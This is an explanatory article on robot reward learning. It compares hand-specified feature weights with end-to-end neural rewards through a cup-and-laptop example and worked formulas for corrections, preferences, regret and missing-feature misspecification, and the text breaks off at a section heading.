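# Hand-specified features or end-to-end learning: how robots learn rewards for tasks their designers did not expect

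## How a robot learns a reward from people

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers what a person wants from the person's behaviour. The robot estimates a reward function, which scores each state of the robot and its surroundings, and then plans motions with a high total score rather than simply copying the behaviour. People provide evidence about the reward function by showing the robot a motion, pushing its arm while it moves, or choosing between motions that it performs.

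Researchers took up the approach because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, distance from the car ahead, the kerb and pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and other things. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently put numbers on those trade-offs. They reported that engineers often kept adjusting the reward by hand until the robot behaved as intended.

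When a robot learns its reward from people, designers don't have to write the reward by hand, but they still have to choose how the robot learns it. They can give the robot a short list of things to measure and let it learn how much each one counts, or they can let a neural network learn the whole rule from the robot's raw data. If the list covers the task, the robot can learn from very little human input. A network usually needs more, but nobody has to think of the right measurements beforehand. Roboticists disagree about which option works better for people who ask for something the designers did not foresee.

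### The cup and the laptop

Many studies of reward learning use a version of the same task, in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a goal on a table with a laptop in the way. *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a post on the robotics news site Robohub, describes a study in which ten participants pushed an arm to teach it to hold a cup upright, move closer to the table, and go around a laptop instead of over it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses the same three tasks with a real arm and simulated teachers.

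The state, written s, describes the scene at one moment: the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it, here the cup, the laptop and the goal. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states that the arm passes through from start to finish. The reward function r gives each state a number, and the reward of a whole trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

R(ξ) = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_H)

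where H is the number of time steps in the task. A trajectory that spends ten steps in a bad place therefore loses more than one that spends a single step there.

A feature is a number computed from the state that measures one aspect of the task. For the cup, designers might program two features, the distance φ₁ from the cup to the goal and the height φ₂ of the cup above the table, both in metres. Each feature has a weight, θ₁ or θ₂, that sets how much it counts in the reward. Suppose one person's weights are −2 for goal distance and −1 for height. A state with the cup 0.5 m from the goal and 0.2 m above the table then scores −2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = −1.2. If the cup is 0.6 m above the table at the same distance from the goal, the score falls to −1.6. Someone who does not mind how high the cup travels would have a height weight of zero, so a robot that served both people would need to learn a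 different set of weights θ for each.

### Two ways to write the reward

That weighted sum is the standard form of feature-based reward learning. End-to-end reward learning replaces it with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the score.

| | Feature-based reward learning | End-to-end reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | r(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s) | r(s) = output of a neural network with parameters θ, given s |
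| What designers supply | the features φ | the contents of the raw state and the layout of the network |
| What the robot learns | one weight per feature | every parameter of the network |
| For the cup | two numbers, for goal distance and height | a map from joint and object positions to a score |

The symbol θ stands for feature weights in one column and network parameters in the other. A person can check what a feature weight means (for example, that height matters half as much as goal distance), but a single network parameter usually has no such meaning. Mehta and Losey's network has two hidden layers and outputs a score between −1 and +1. Their robot averages the scores of three such networks, each trained separately on the same human input.

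In comparing hand-specified features with end-to-end learning, the inputs to the reward function matter more than its flexibility. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a finite set of features limits which rewards the robot can learn, whatever function is applied to them. A neural network given only goal distance and table height can represent almost any function of those two numbers, but it will still give equal scores to two states that differ only in how near the cup is to the laptop.

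Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) noted in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the weighted sum is a special case of a neural network, with a single linear output connected directly to the inputs. Designers who have some useful features can therefore append them to the raw state and train a network on both. Mehta and Losey's method includes this option.

Designers still have to choose what goes into the raw state. If they left out the laptop's position, a network could at best learn to avoid one region of the table, which would stop helping as soon as someone moved the laptop.

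### From human input to a reward

In a demonstration, the person guides the robot's arm by hand through the whole task, around the laptop and on to the goal. In a correction, the robot moves by itself, and the person pushes the arm aside for part of the motion when they see the cup drifting towards the laptop. In a preference, the person only watches two or more motions and says which is best.

These inputs look very different, but a robot has to turn each of them into evidence about the same reward function. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating each input as a choice from a set of options. For a preference between two motions, the set contains those two motions. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have shown. For a correction, it contains every push the person could have given, and the robot has to work out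 what whole motion each push stands for. Robots often do this by smoothly deforming the planned trajectory, so that a push at one point also shifts the points before and after it while the ends stay in place.

The size of the set of options a person chooses from affects how much the robot can learn from one input. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which a robot must reach a goal without crossing a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot can learn about the rug from the choice but not about the goal. It can learn about both from a demonstration, because the person could have stopped elsewhere. But nobody lists the options for a demonstration, so the robot's designers have to assume them, and they may be wrong. Mehta and Losey mention a teacher who cannot reach the far side of the table, so every demonstration stops short of the intended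 goal. A robot that assumes the teacher could have chosen any trajectory will infer that the teacher wanted the cup where the demonstrations stopped.

People also make mistakes, so most methods assume that the person is noisily rational: better options are more probable, but the best one is not certain. In symbols,

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β × R(ξ))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing exp(β × R(ξ)) by its sum over all the options gives the probability. The number β sets how closely the person's choices follow the reward. Suppose a person compares two motions whose rewards differ by 1. With β = 0, the person chooses at random and picks the better motion half the time. With β = 1, the probability of picking it is 73%, and with β = 5 it exceeds 99%. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Jeon and colleagues derive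 this model by assuming that the person settles for options that are good enough on average. The further below the best the person will settle, the lower β is.

The robot then runs the model in reverse. It asks how probable the person's input would be under each candidate reward, and shifts its estimate towards the candidates that make the input probable. This is Bayes' rule:

P(θ | input) ∝ P(input | θ) × P(θ)

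Here P(θ) is the robot's estimate before the input. Consider two candidates, equally probable at first: the person wants the cup low, or the person does not care about height. The robot shows a low motion and a high one that are otherwise alike, and the person picks the low one. Suppose that β = 1 and that, under the first candidate, the low motion's reward is higher by 2. A person who wants the cup low would pick the low motion with probability 88%, and one who does not care would pick it with probability 50%. The choice therefore raises the probability that height matters from 50% to 64%, and a second choice of the same kind raises it to 76%. With many features, or with a network, such exact calculations are usually impractical, so researchers approximate them or use the single set of weights or parameters that makes the observed inputs most probable.

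### From a reward to a motion, and how to score it

A learned reward only measures how good each state is, so the robot still needs a planner to find a trajectory. Mehta and Losey treat this as constrained optimisation, in which the robot finds the trajectory with the highest total reward among those that begin at the arm's current position (and end at the goal, if the robot knows it in advance). Their robot solves this numerically, using a model of its own joints. Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error. Mehta and Losey avoid it because repeated trials take time and can be unsafe when a person shares the space with the arm.

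Planning and learning can alternate within a single motion. Robots have long yielded to a push like a spring and then returned to their old path. In the method Robohub describes, the robot yields, compares the features of the pushed trajectory with those of its plan, changes its weights in the direction of the difference, and replans the rest of the motion.

Whether this leads to the right motion depends on what the person asks for. Suppose the designers programmed only two features, distance to the goal and height above the table. If a person wants the cup to travel low over the table, some setting of the two weights expresses that preference, so the task is expected. If the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, no setting works, because the reward depends on a feature the robot doesn't have. This task is unexpected, and the robot may mistake the person's pushes for evidence about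 height. Even an ordinary request is unexpected if a particular robot lacks the features to represent it, and this one becomes expected once somebody adds laptop distance to the list.

Experimenters measure the damage as regret, which is the true reward of the best trajectory minus the true reward of the trajectory the robot chose. Suppose the person's true reward for each state is the negative of the distance to the goal in metres, minus another 2 whenever the cup is above the laptop. The arm can make two motions at the same height, each with four states.

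| Motion | Distances to the goal (m) | States above the laptop | Reward from goal distance alone | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 1 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| Around the laptop | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A robot that scores only goal distance carries the cup above the laptop, because that motion scores −1.8 and the alternative scores −2.0. By the person's standard, the chosen motion is worth −3.8 and the best one −2.0, so the regret is −2.0 − (−3.8) = 1.8. A regret of zero would mean that the robot did as well as possible. Here the planner correctly chose the motion with the higher score, so the regret comes entirely from the robot's reward.

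To compute regret, the experimenter has to know the true reward, which is one reason many studies use a simulated human, a program that gives feedback according to a reward the experimenter has written. With real participants, the experimenter assigns a task and writes down a reward for it, so the measured regret is only as accurate as that description of the task. Regret also depends on the scale of the reward, so a regret of 2 in one experiment and 4 in another does not show that the second robot did worse.

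### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Roboticists use "end-to-end" both for learning a reward from the raw state and for learning a policy, a rule that maps each state directly to an action. Mehta and Losey compare their reward learner with three baselines that they call end-to-end. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in the person's demonstrations and corrections. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function. The third baseline, built for Atari video games, first imitates demonstrations and then learns a reward from preferences. Readers therefore need to check whether a result against "end-to-end learning" concerns rewards, policies or a mixture of the two.

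The difference matters most when the surroundings change. A policy trained on demonstrations with the laptop on the left may have learned only to swing right. A reward that penalises closeness to the laptop still applies when the laptop moves, so the planner can use it to find a new path. Abbeel and Ng made the same point about driving, where repeating an expert's exact trajectory fails because the traffic differs every time. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and considered this a founding assumption of reinforcement learning. In their simulated grid world, learning a reward took far fewer demonstrations than imitating the expert's actions. But their reward learner also had exactly the right features, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from the features rather than from learning a reward. Bobu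 and colleagues warn that a reward learned from raw states can also fail in situations unlike those demonstrated.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to deep networks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to the online forum LessWrong, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal. They therefore preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

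Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a robot can perform as well as an expert without knowing the true reward. If the robot's behaviour accumulates the same amount of every feature as the expert's, it scores as well as the expert under any weights on those features. Their program learned five driving styles from two minutes of simulated driving each, including one that hit as many other cars as possible. The robot is guaranteed to match the expert only if the features can express the true reward, and Abbeel and Ng named constructing features automatically as an important open problem.

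Matching the expert's features still left many possible behaviours, and human demonstrations are rarely perfect. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed both problems with the exponential model described above. They chose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's features and adds no further preferences. They fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, describing each route with 22 features such as road type and turns. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the approach as an answer to the ambiguity of IRL.

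All of this work took the features as given. Deep IRL, which represents the reward with a neural network, grew from about 2016 because researchers were frustrated with having to choose them. Wulfmeier and colleagues had put a network inside the maximum-entropy method in 2015 and tested it on simplified benchmarks. Their basic network still took features as its input, though an extension learned spatial features from raw grids. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, applied the idea to a physical robot, which learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack without any hand-written features. They listed what earlier designers had needed to supply, including, for robot table tennis, the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. They also conceded that a network can learn rewards that lack the structure such features impose, and they added two constraints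 on training to make up for some of that loss.

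## The case for features specified in advance

Designers of a household robot arm know a good deal about carrying cups before anyone buys it. A tilted cup spills, a cup that falls from a height breaks, and coffee ruins laptops. But they don't know how much weight a particular owner gives to each of these. Roboticists who favour features specified in advance would program in the features that might matter and leave only the weights for the owner to teach.

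The main argument for specifying features in advance is that people give robots very little input. Someone who sees a robot arm tilting a cup will push the arm once or twice and expect it to keep the cup upright from then on. In the experiments in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a whole motion lasted only 15 seconds. Pushes are also imprecise, because an arm with seven joints is awkward to steer and a person who lowers the cup may tilt it by accident. If the robot has to learn from a few rough pushes that height matters at all, it has less evidence left for learning how much it matters.

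Designers could go further and write the whole reward, weights included. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, compared that option with learning the weights from people. They programmed some preferences by hand, such as keeping a glass of water upright, but found others hard to specify, such as not carrying heavy objects over fragile ones. They scored each method by dividing the expert rating of its top-ranked motion by the best rating available. The hand-coded planner averaged 0.44 on household tasks and 0.57 at a grocery checkout, while the robot that learned its weights averaged 0.85 and 0.89. The hand-coded planner contained only some of the preferences, so programming more of them might have narrowed the gap.

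### Learning from one push

The study of physical corrections described on Robohub comes from a 2017 conference paper in which Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues derived a rule for turning a push into new weights. The rule uses the feature totals Φ(ξ), which sum each feature over all the states in a trajectory ξ. With weights θ, the trajectory's reward is θ·Φ(ξ).

When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned trajectory to estimate the one that the person would have preferred:

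ξ_corrected = ξ_planned + μA⁻¹U

Here U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros at every other moment, and μ sets how far the path bends for a given force. The matrix A keeps the bend smooth by tying each point to its neighbours.

Suppose the planned path has five points and the person presses down at the third, lowering it by 0.2 m. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used in 2021, the neighbouring points move half as far.

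| Point on the path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned height (m) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Corrected height (m) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The robot then moves its weights in the direction of the change in the totals:

θ' = θ + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

If the height weight was 0 and the step size α is 0.5, the new weight is 0 + 0.5 × (2.0 − 2.4) = −0.2. Height now lowers the reward, so the robot replans and carries the cup lower for the rest of the motion. It repeats the calculation at every time step while the person keeps pushing.

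The rule follows from the noisily rational model. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people want a trajectory with a high reward but also avoid pushing harder than they need to:

P(corrected | planned, θ) ∝ exp(R(corrected) − λ‖corrected − planned‖²)

where λ sets how strongly they avoid effort. To get an exact probability, the robot would have to integrate over every trajectory the person might have wanted, which takes too long. An approximation around the planned trajectory removes the integral and leaves the difference R(corrected) − R(planned) in the exponent. The robot then looks for weights that make this difference large without moving far from its initial weights θ₀. For a single push, it maximises

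θ·(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

and the maximum is at θ₀ + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)), which is the update rule. The derivation also gives α a meaning. It is the variance of the robot's initial belief about the weights, so designers who trust their initial weights should make it small.

The derivation treats each push as independent evidence, but people often use several pushes to make one correction. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to learn from connected pushes together.

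### Experiments with physical corrections

The ten participants in Bajcsy and colleagues' study all had technical backgrounds. The experimenters showed them the motion they were supposed to obtain. They then did each of the three cup tasks twice with the arm learning from their pushes and twice with it only springing back to its old path. When the arm learned, people used less force, spent less time pushing, and got closer to the desired motion. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 on average, against 1.7 when it only sprang back.

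These are large differences, but the comparison was with a robot that could not learn at all. The learning robot's problem was also easy, because its reward had two features, speed and the one that mattered for the task, and a single unknown weight was enough to describe what the person wanted. The experiment therefore supports learning from pushes more than it supports specifying features. The 2021 article by Losey and colleagues reports on the same ten participants, so it is not a replication.

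Their article also covers a second experiment, with twelve people, on accidental changes. If the person in the example above accidentally tilts the cup while lowering it, raising the tilt total by 0.1, the rule adds 0.05 to the tilt weight and the robot starts to favour tilted cups. Losey and colleagues addressed this by scaling the features so that their changes were comparable, then updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the robot would update only the height weight.

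When both the height and tilt weights started out wrong, people who used this version ended with more accurate weights. When only the height weight was wrong, the results were mixed, because the robot better preserved the correct tilt weight but learned the height weight less well. In both tasks the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but there was no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed. The remedy works only because the designers have already divided the task into aspects that a person might want to change one at a time.

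### Combining demonstrations, corrections and preferences

The push rule keeps one best estimate of the weights. A Bayesian robot instead keeps a probability for every setting of the weights it considers, which makes it easy to combine different kinds of input. Mehta and Losey write the standard form as

P(θ | D, C, Q) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(C | θ) × P(Q | θ) × P(θ)

where D, C and Q are the demonstrations, corrections and preferences that the person has given. This is Bayes' rule again, with a separate likelihood, P(input | θ), for each kind of input.

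In the earlier example, the person either wants the cup low or does not care about height. Choosing the low motion was 1.76 times as probable under the first candidate (88% against 50%). Suppose the person also gives a demonstration that is twice as probable under that candidate and a push that is three times as probable. Multiplying the ratios gives 2 × 3 × 1.76 ≈ 10.6, so the probability that the person wants the cup low rises from 50% to 91%. The order of the inputs does not affect the result.

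The multiplication is valid only if the inputs are independent given the weights. A teacher's limited reach may distort every demonstration and push in the same way, and the robot will then assign high probability to the wrong weights.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2022) uses the Bayesian approach in a method called DemPref. The robot forms an initial belief from demonstrations, then refines it by asking the person to choose between motions. A robot that keeps a probability for each candidate reward function can also choose informative questions. If two equally probable candidates both predict that the person will pick the low motion with probability 88%, the answer doesn't help the robot determine which candidate is right. If one predicts 88% and the other 12%, the answer provides about 0.47 bits of information on average,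 out of the one bit needed to identify the right candidate.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, found that a robot that starts from demonstrations can form a wrong initial belief about some features because people neglect those features while they demonstrate. The robot then uses its first questions to correct the error. In their simulations, a robot that discarded what the demonstrations implied about neglected features scored 13% higher after five questions than one that kept it.

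### Why a short feature list saves data

When someone presses the cup down, the joint angles change, the cup comes nearer to the table, and it may also come nearer to a plate. If the robot has only two features, height and distance to the goal, it can explain the push in only a few ways, and height is the obvious one. It then applies that explanation to the whole table. If the robot instead uses a network that takes joint angles and object positions as input, it could explain the same push by the angle of the elbow or by that one spot on the table. These explanations fit the push equally well but predict different rewards elsewhere, so the robot needs more data to choose between them.

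Counting parameters gives a rough idea of the difference. A person's choice between two motions gives a robot at most one bit of information. To set each of three weights to one of eight levels, the robot must identify one of 8³ = 512 combinations, which takes at least nine choices even if people never make mistakes. A network with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units has 3,584 parameters in its first layer, 16,512 in its second and 129 in its output, for a total of 20,225. Setting each of these to one of eight levels would take more than 60,000 choices by the same calculation.

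A network needs far less than that figure. Many different settings of its parameters lead to the same motions, and the robot has to find only one that ranks motions correctly. Training methods can also favour simple functions over complicated ones, and a whole demonstration can provide far more than one bit of information. But learning three weights can take more data than one would expect for so few. If an apple always sits beside the laptop, no number of demonstrations in that scene will show which of the two the person is avoiding.

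A list of features specified in advance does not have to be very short. Jain and colleagues' robots used 75 features for the arm's posture, the movement of the object it carried, and distances to nearby surfaces. Other features described pairs of objects by their properties, such as liquid and electronic, with four weights for each pair of properties. The six properties that Jain and colleagues give as an example add 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 weights, for a total of 219.

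The robot learned by coactive learning, in which a person only has to show a motion slightly better than the robot's proposal, not the best one. People either picked a better motion from a ranked list or moved one point of the proposed path. The robot then changed its weights by the difference in feature totals between the two motions, as in the push rule, but between attempts rather than during a motion. Five students trained a Baxter robot on ten checkout tasks each, and two trained a PR2 robot on household tasks. They gave about five inputs per task on average, and training Baxter took 5.5 minutes per task. The Baxter users' average ratings of their own results ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5.

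Jain and colleagues also proved a limit on the robot's average regret after T rounds of feedback:

average regret ≤ 2C‖w‖ / (κ√T) + an error term

Here w is the person's true weights, C is the greatest length of the feature vector, and κ is the fraction of the possible improvement that the person makes in each round. The error term covers feedback that falls short of that fraction. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first part of the limit. The number of weights does not appear in the limit, but a longer list of features can raise C, because n features that each lie between 0 and 1 can form a vector of length √n. The proof assumes that some setting of the robot's weights matches what the person wants.

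So features save data mainly by ruling out irrelevant explanations, and a robot may need less input with 200 well-chosen features than with ten poor ones. None of these experiments measured how much data features save compared with a neural network, but later studies, including Mehta and Losey's, did.

### Readable weights, moved objects and quick updates

Engineers can inspect a robot's feature weights and notice, for example, that it has learned to favour tilted cups. They have to interpret the weights carefully, because each weight depends on the units of its feature. If they measure height in centimetres instead of metres, the same preference has a weight a hundred times smaller. Weights can also mislead when the robot has learned from too few scenes. In the example with the apple, the robot may put a large weight on distance to the apple, which an engineer could easily mistake for a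 preference about fruit.

Readable weights may not help the people teaching the robot unless somebody shows them those weights. In the 2017 study, participants found the learning robot no more predictable than the one that did not learn (average ratings 4.7 and 4.9). They saw the robot's new motion but not the single number it had changed, and one remarked that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

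Features also help a reward carry over to new scenes, because designers can define them relative to objects. Losey and colleagues argue that a robot corrected to move closer to one table will also move closer to a second, because the same weight applies to both. Jain and colleagues tested this more broadly by training a robot on some tasks and then changing the object it carried, the surroundings, or both. In all three cases it began with better motions than an untrained robot, although the untrained robot caught up as people gave it more feedback. Changing both was the hardest case. The experimenters gave the robot the properties of every object, so errors in recognising a laptop or an egg carton could not affect the results.

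A robot can also carry a learned weight over to a task where it doesn't apply. Someone who wants a full cup kept close to the table may not care how high the robot carries an empty box. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should apply what it learns in one task to another.

Updating a few weights is fast, taking only a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each feature, so most of the computation goes into replanning the motion. The rule is this simple because it relies on approximations. Losey and colleagues measured their effect in a simulation small enough for a fuller calculation, in which the robot kept probabilities for two possible weights. The quick rule did somewhat worse, with a normalised regret of 0.62 against 0.55 for the fuller method, but the researchers considered the difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and a robot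 that did not learn.

In another simulation, a robot using the quick rule needed four pushes before it avoided a laptop unaided. A robot that kept each bent path without learning any weights required more pushes and more effort. However, under the quick rule a push changes the path but not its timing, so a person cannot use pushes to teach the robot to slow down near the laptop. Fast learning may not be unique to features, since Mehta and Losey also describe their neural network method as working in real time.

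### Linear rewards in 2026

Some roboticists still use weighted sums of features, even though neural networks are now common. Merker and colleagues (2026) use them to study underspecified features, which are features on the robot's list whose weights are unclear from the human input. They adopt the linear form from earlier research without arguing for it, but their method depends on treating each feature separately.

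The robot first sorts its features into those whose weights it learned well from the demonstrations, those whose weights are still unclear, and those that are irrelevant to the task. It keeps its belief about the well-learned weights, resets its belief about the unclear ones, and holds the irrelevant ones near zero. It then focuses its questions on the unclear weights. It can also tell the person, in words, which feature to look at when comparing two motions.

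Twelve people tried the method in a simulated coffee task, answering ten questions for each of two underspecified features. Both the revised belief and the verbal explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together worked better than either alone. People also found the questions easier when they came with an explanation. This study is better evidence for readable features than the 2017 study, because its robot named the feature it was unsure about.

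The experiment gave the robot the correct list of underspecified features, so it did not test whether the robot could find them by itself. In the simulations, the robot had to find them, and mistakes in sorting the features made its starting belief worse. When only one feature was unclear, the reward learned with explanations improved early but then got worse, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant also did not know how much priority to give the named feature. In the final rankings, participants did not significantly prefer having explanations.

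Merker and colleagues allow for features that a robot learns or a language model proposes, as well as those that designers write by hand. But every feature has to be on the list before the robot starts asking questions, so the robot can ask how much the laptop matters only if it already measures its distance from the laptop.

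## What the robot learns when a feature is missing, and how it can notice

People will push a robot arm away from a laptop whether or not the robot's features include distance to the laptop. If they don't, the rule that learns from pushes cannot ignore the push, so it changes the weights of the features the robot does have.

### A sideways push that teaches height

Suppose the robot has a single feature, closeness to the table, which its designers defined as 1 m minus the cup's height. The feature's weight starts at 0. A person sees the cup heading over the laptop and pushes it sideways. Their hand also presses down, so the bent path runs 2 cm lower than the planned one at each of 10 points. This raises the feature total by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 m. With a step size α of 5, the feature's weight rises by 5 × 0.2 = 1.

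The robot now prefers low paths. But its score still doesn't include the laptop, so the arm crosses the laptop again, this time closer to the keyboard. If the person pushes twice more with the same slight downward pressure, the weight rises to 2 and then to 3.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar mistake. A person pushes a robot arm carrying a cup because she wants it farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. It detects that the push moved the cup nearer to the table, and it carries the cup lower from then on.

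If the person's hand had lifted the cup by 2 cm instead, the weight would have fallen by 1. Slips in both directions would partly cancel over many pushes, but the weight on height would keep changing in the meantime. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this, in which someone tries to turn a cup upright and a robot whose only feature is distance from the table follows an oscillating path.

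In Losey and colleagues' experiment, updating only the feature that changed most helped with accidental changes. It does not help here because the robot has only one feature, closeness to the table, and no others to compare it with.

### Why more answers need not help

Even with a lot of human input, such errors won't average out if the missing feature tends to vary with a known one.

Suppose a robot measures only height. It shows a person pairs of motions, in which one motion is always one unit higher than the other, and asks which motion they prefer in each pair. The person doesn't care about height, only about keeping the robot away from the laptop. In 40% of the pairs, the lower motion crosses the laptop and the higher one avoids it, so the person picks the higher one. In the other 60%, neither motion goes near the laptop, so the person picks at random. Overall, they pick the higher motion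 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time.

With a height weight of w and β = 1, the noisily rational model predicts that the person picks the higher motion with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). This probability is 70% when w = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

| Answers | Higher motion picked | Best-fitting weight | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.85 | −0.5 to 2.2 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
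| 1,000 | 700 | 0.85 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

After ten answers, the robot still assigns a substantial probability to the correct weight, zero. After 100, that probability is close to zero, and the robot will carry cups high over empty tables too. The weight it learns also depends on which questions it asked. If the higher motion had avoided the laptop in 80% of the pairs, the person would have picked the higher motion 90% of the time, and the robot would have learned a weight of 2.2, even though the person's preferences were the same.

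The robot can't detect the missing feature from these answers, because its model predicts 70% and the person picks the higher motion 70% of the time, so it would need to ask different questions. Suppose half the pairs differed in height by one unit and half by two, with the laptop at stake in 40% of each half. The person would still pick the higher motion 70% of the time in both halves. No height weight predicts that, because in the robot's model a person who picks the higher motion 70% of the time at one unit would pick it more often at two. The best-fitting weight is about 0.52, which predicts 63% for the small difference and 74% for the large one. With enough answers the robot would become almost certain of 0.52, although both predictions are wrong.

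Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general result of this kind. When none of the candidates is correct, Bayesian inference still settles near one of them as data accumulate. It settles near the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

KL = Σ P_true(x) × ln(P_true(x) / P_candidate(x))

The sum runs over every input x that the person might give. The divergence is zero if the candidate predicts each input with the right frequency, and it grows as the predictions get worse. So the robot learns the weights that best predict what people do, which may not be the weights that produce the best motions. In the example, a weight of 0.52 predicts the answers better than a weight of zero, but a robot with a weight of zero would not lift cups needlessly.

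The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent and come from one fixed distribution, that the initial belief gives enough probability to candidates near the closest one, and that the set of candidates is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples that show why such extra assumptions are necessary. A robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers violates the first assumption, so for robots the theorem is better treated as a warning than as an exact forecast. The robot's stated uncertainty also becomes less trustworthy, because the spread of a Bayesian estimate matches the best achievable precision in large samples only when the model is right, according to the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022).

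A robot can still learn the wrong reward when a feature is missing, even if it keeps a probability for every setting of its weights. DemPref works this way, and in one later comparison it became less accurate as it received more preferences.

### How much a missing feature can cost

Some missing features barely matter. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) introduced the teaching risk, a number that measures how badly a learner can go wrong when its features differ from its teacher's.

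They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the teacher's features, with weights w* scaled so that the vector has length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some of the teacher's features or blend several into one. A change v in the features is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The teaching risk is the largest effect that an invisible change of length 1 or less can have on the true reward:

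ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

If A drops some features, the teaching risk ρ is the length of the vector of their weights in w*. Suppose a person's weights are −0.6 for height and −0.8 for closeness to the laptop, so w* has length 1. The teaching risk is 0.8 for a robot that measures only height and 0.6 for one that measures only closeness to the laptop. Dropping a feature whose weight is zero adds nothing to the risk.

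Now suppose the robot watches demonstrations and matches the teacher's total for every feature it can see, as Abbeel and Ng's method does. The difference between the teacher's true reward and the robot's is then at most

ρ × ‖μ_teacher − μ_robot‖

where μ is the vector of average feature totals, with later steps counting for less. If the robot that measures only height matches the teacher's height total but its total for closeness to the laptop is 3 higher, it loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Here the loss equals the limit, because the whole difference lies in the feature the robot can't see. If the robot matches the visible totals only to within ε, the limit becomes ε/σ + ρD. D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two behaviours, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a visible change (1 if A only drops features).

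The second term does not shrink with more demonstrations, and a suboptimal demonstration can even give the learner a better worst-case guarantee than an optimal one. Haug and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells whose rewards rise in equal steps from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. A learner that goes to the left-hand end and alternates between the first two matches everything it can observe of the teacher's behaviour, but collects the worst rewards available. If the teacher instead goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, the worst matching behaviour is to alternate between the second and third, which loses much less reward.

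In simulations on larger grids, with a hundred features and learners that saw random combinations of them, performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues concluded that their limit is generally too pessimistic. A robot can't compute its own teaching risk, because the formula contains the true weights. A teacher who already knows the reward can use it to decide which feature to give the learner next.

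Another of their results is more useful to the robot. Under a technical smoothness assumption, if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the robot can express. So when a person who knows exactly what they want keeps appearing to make mistakes, the robot has some evidence that its features are incomplete.

### Measuring whether a known feature explains a push

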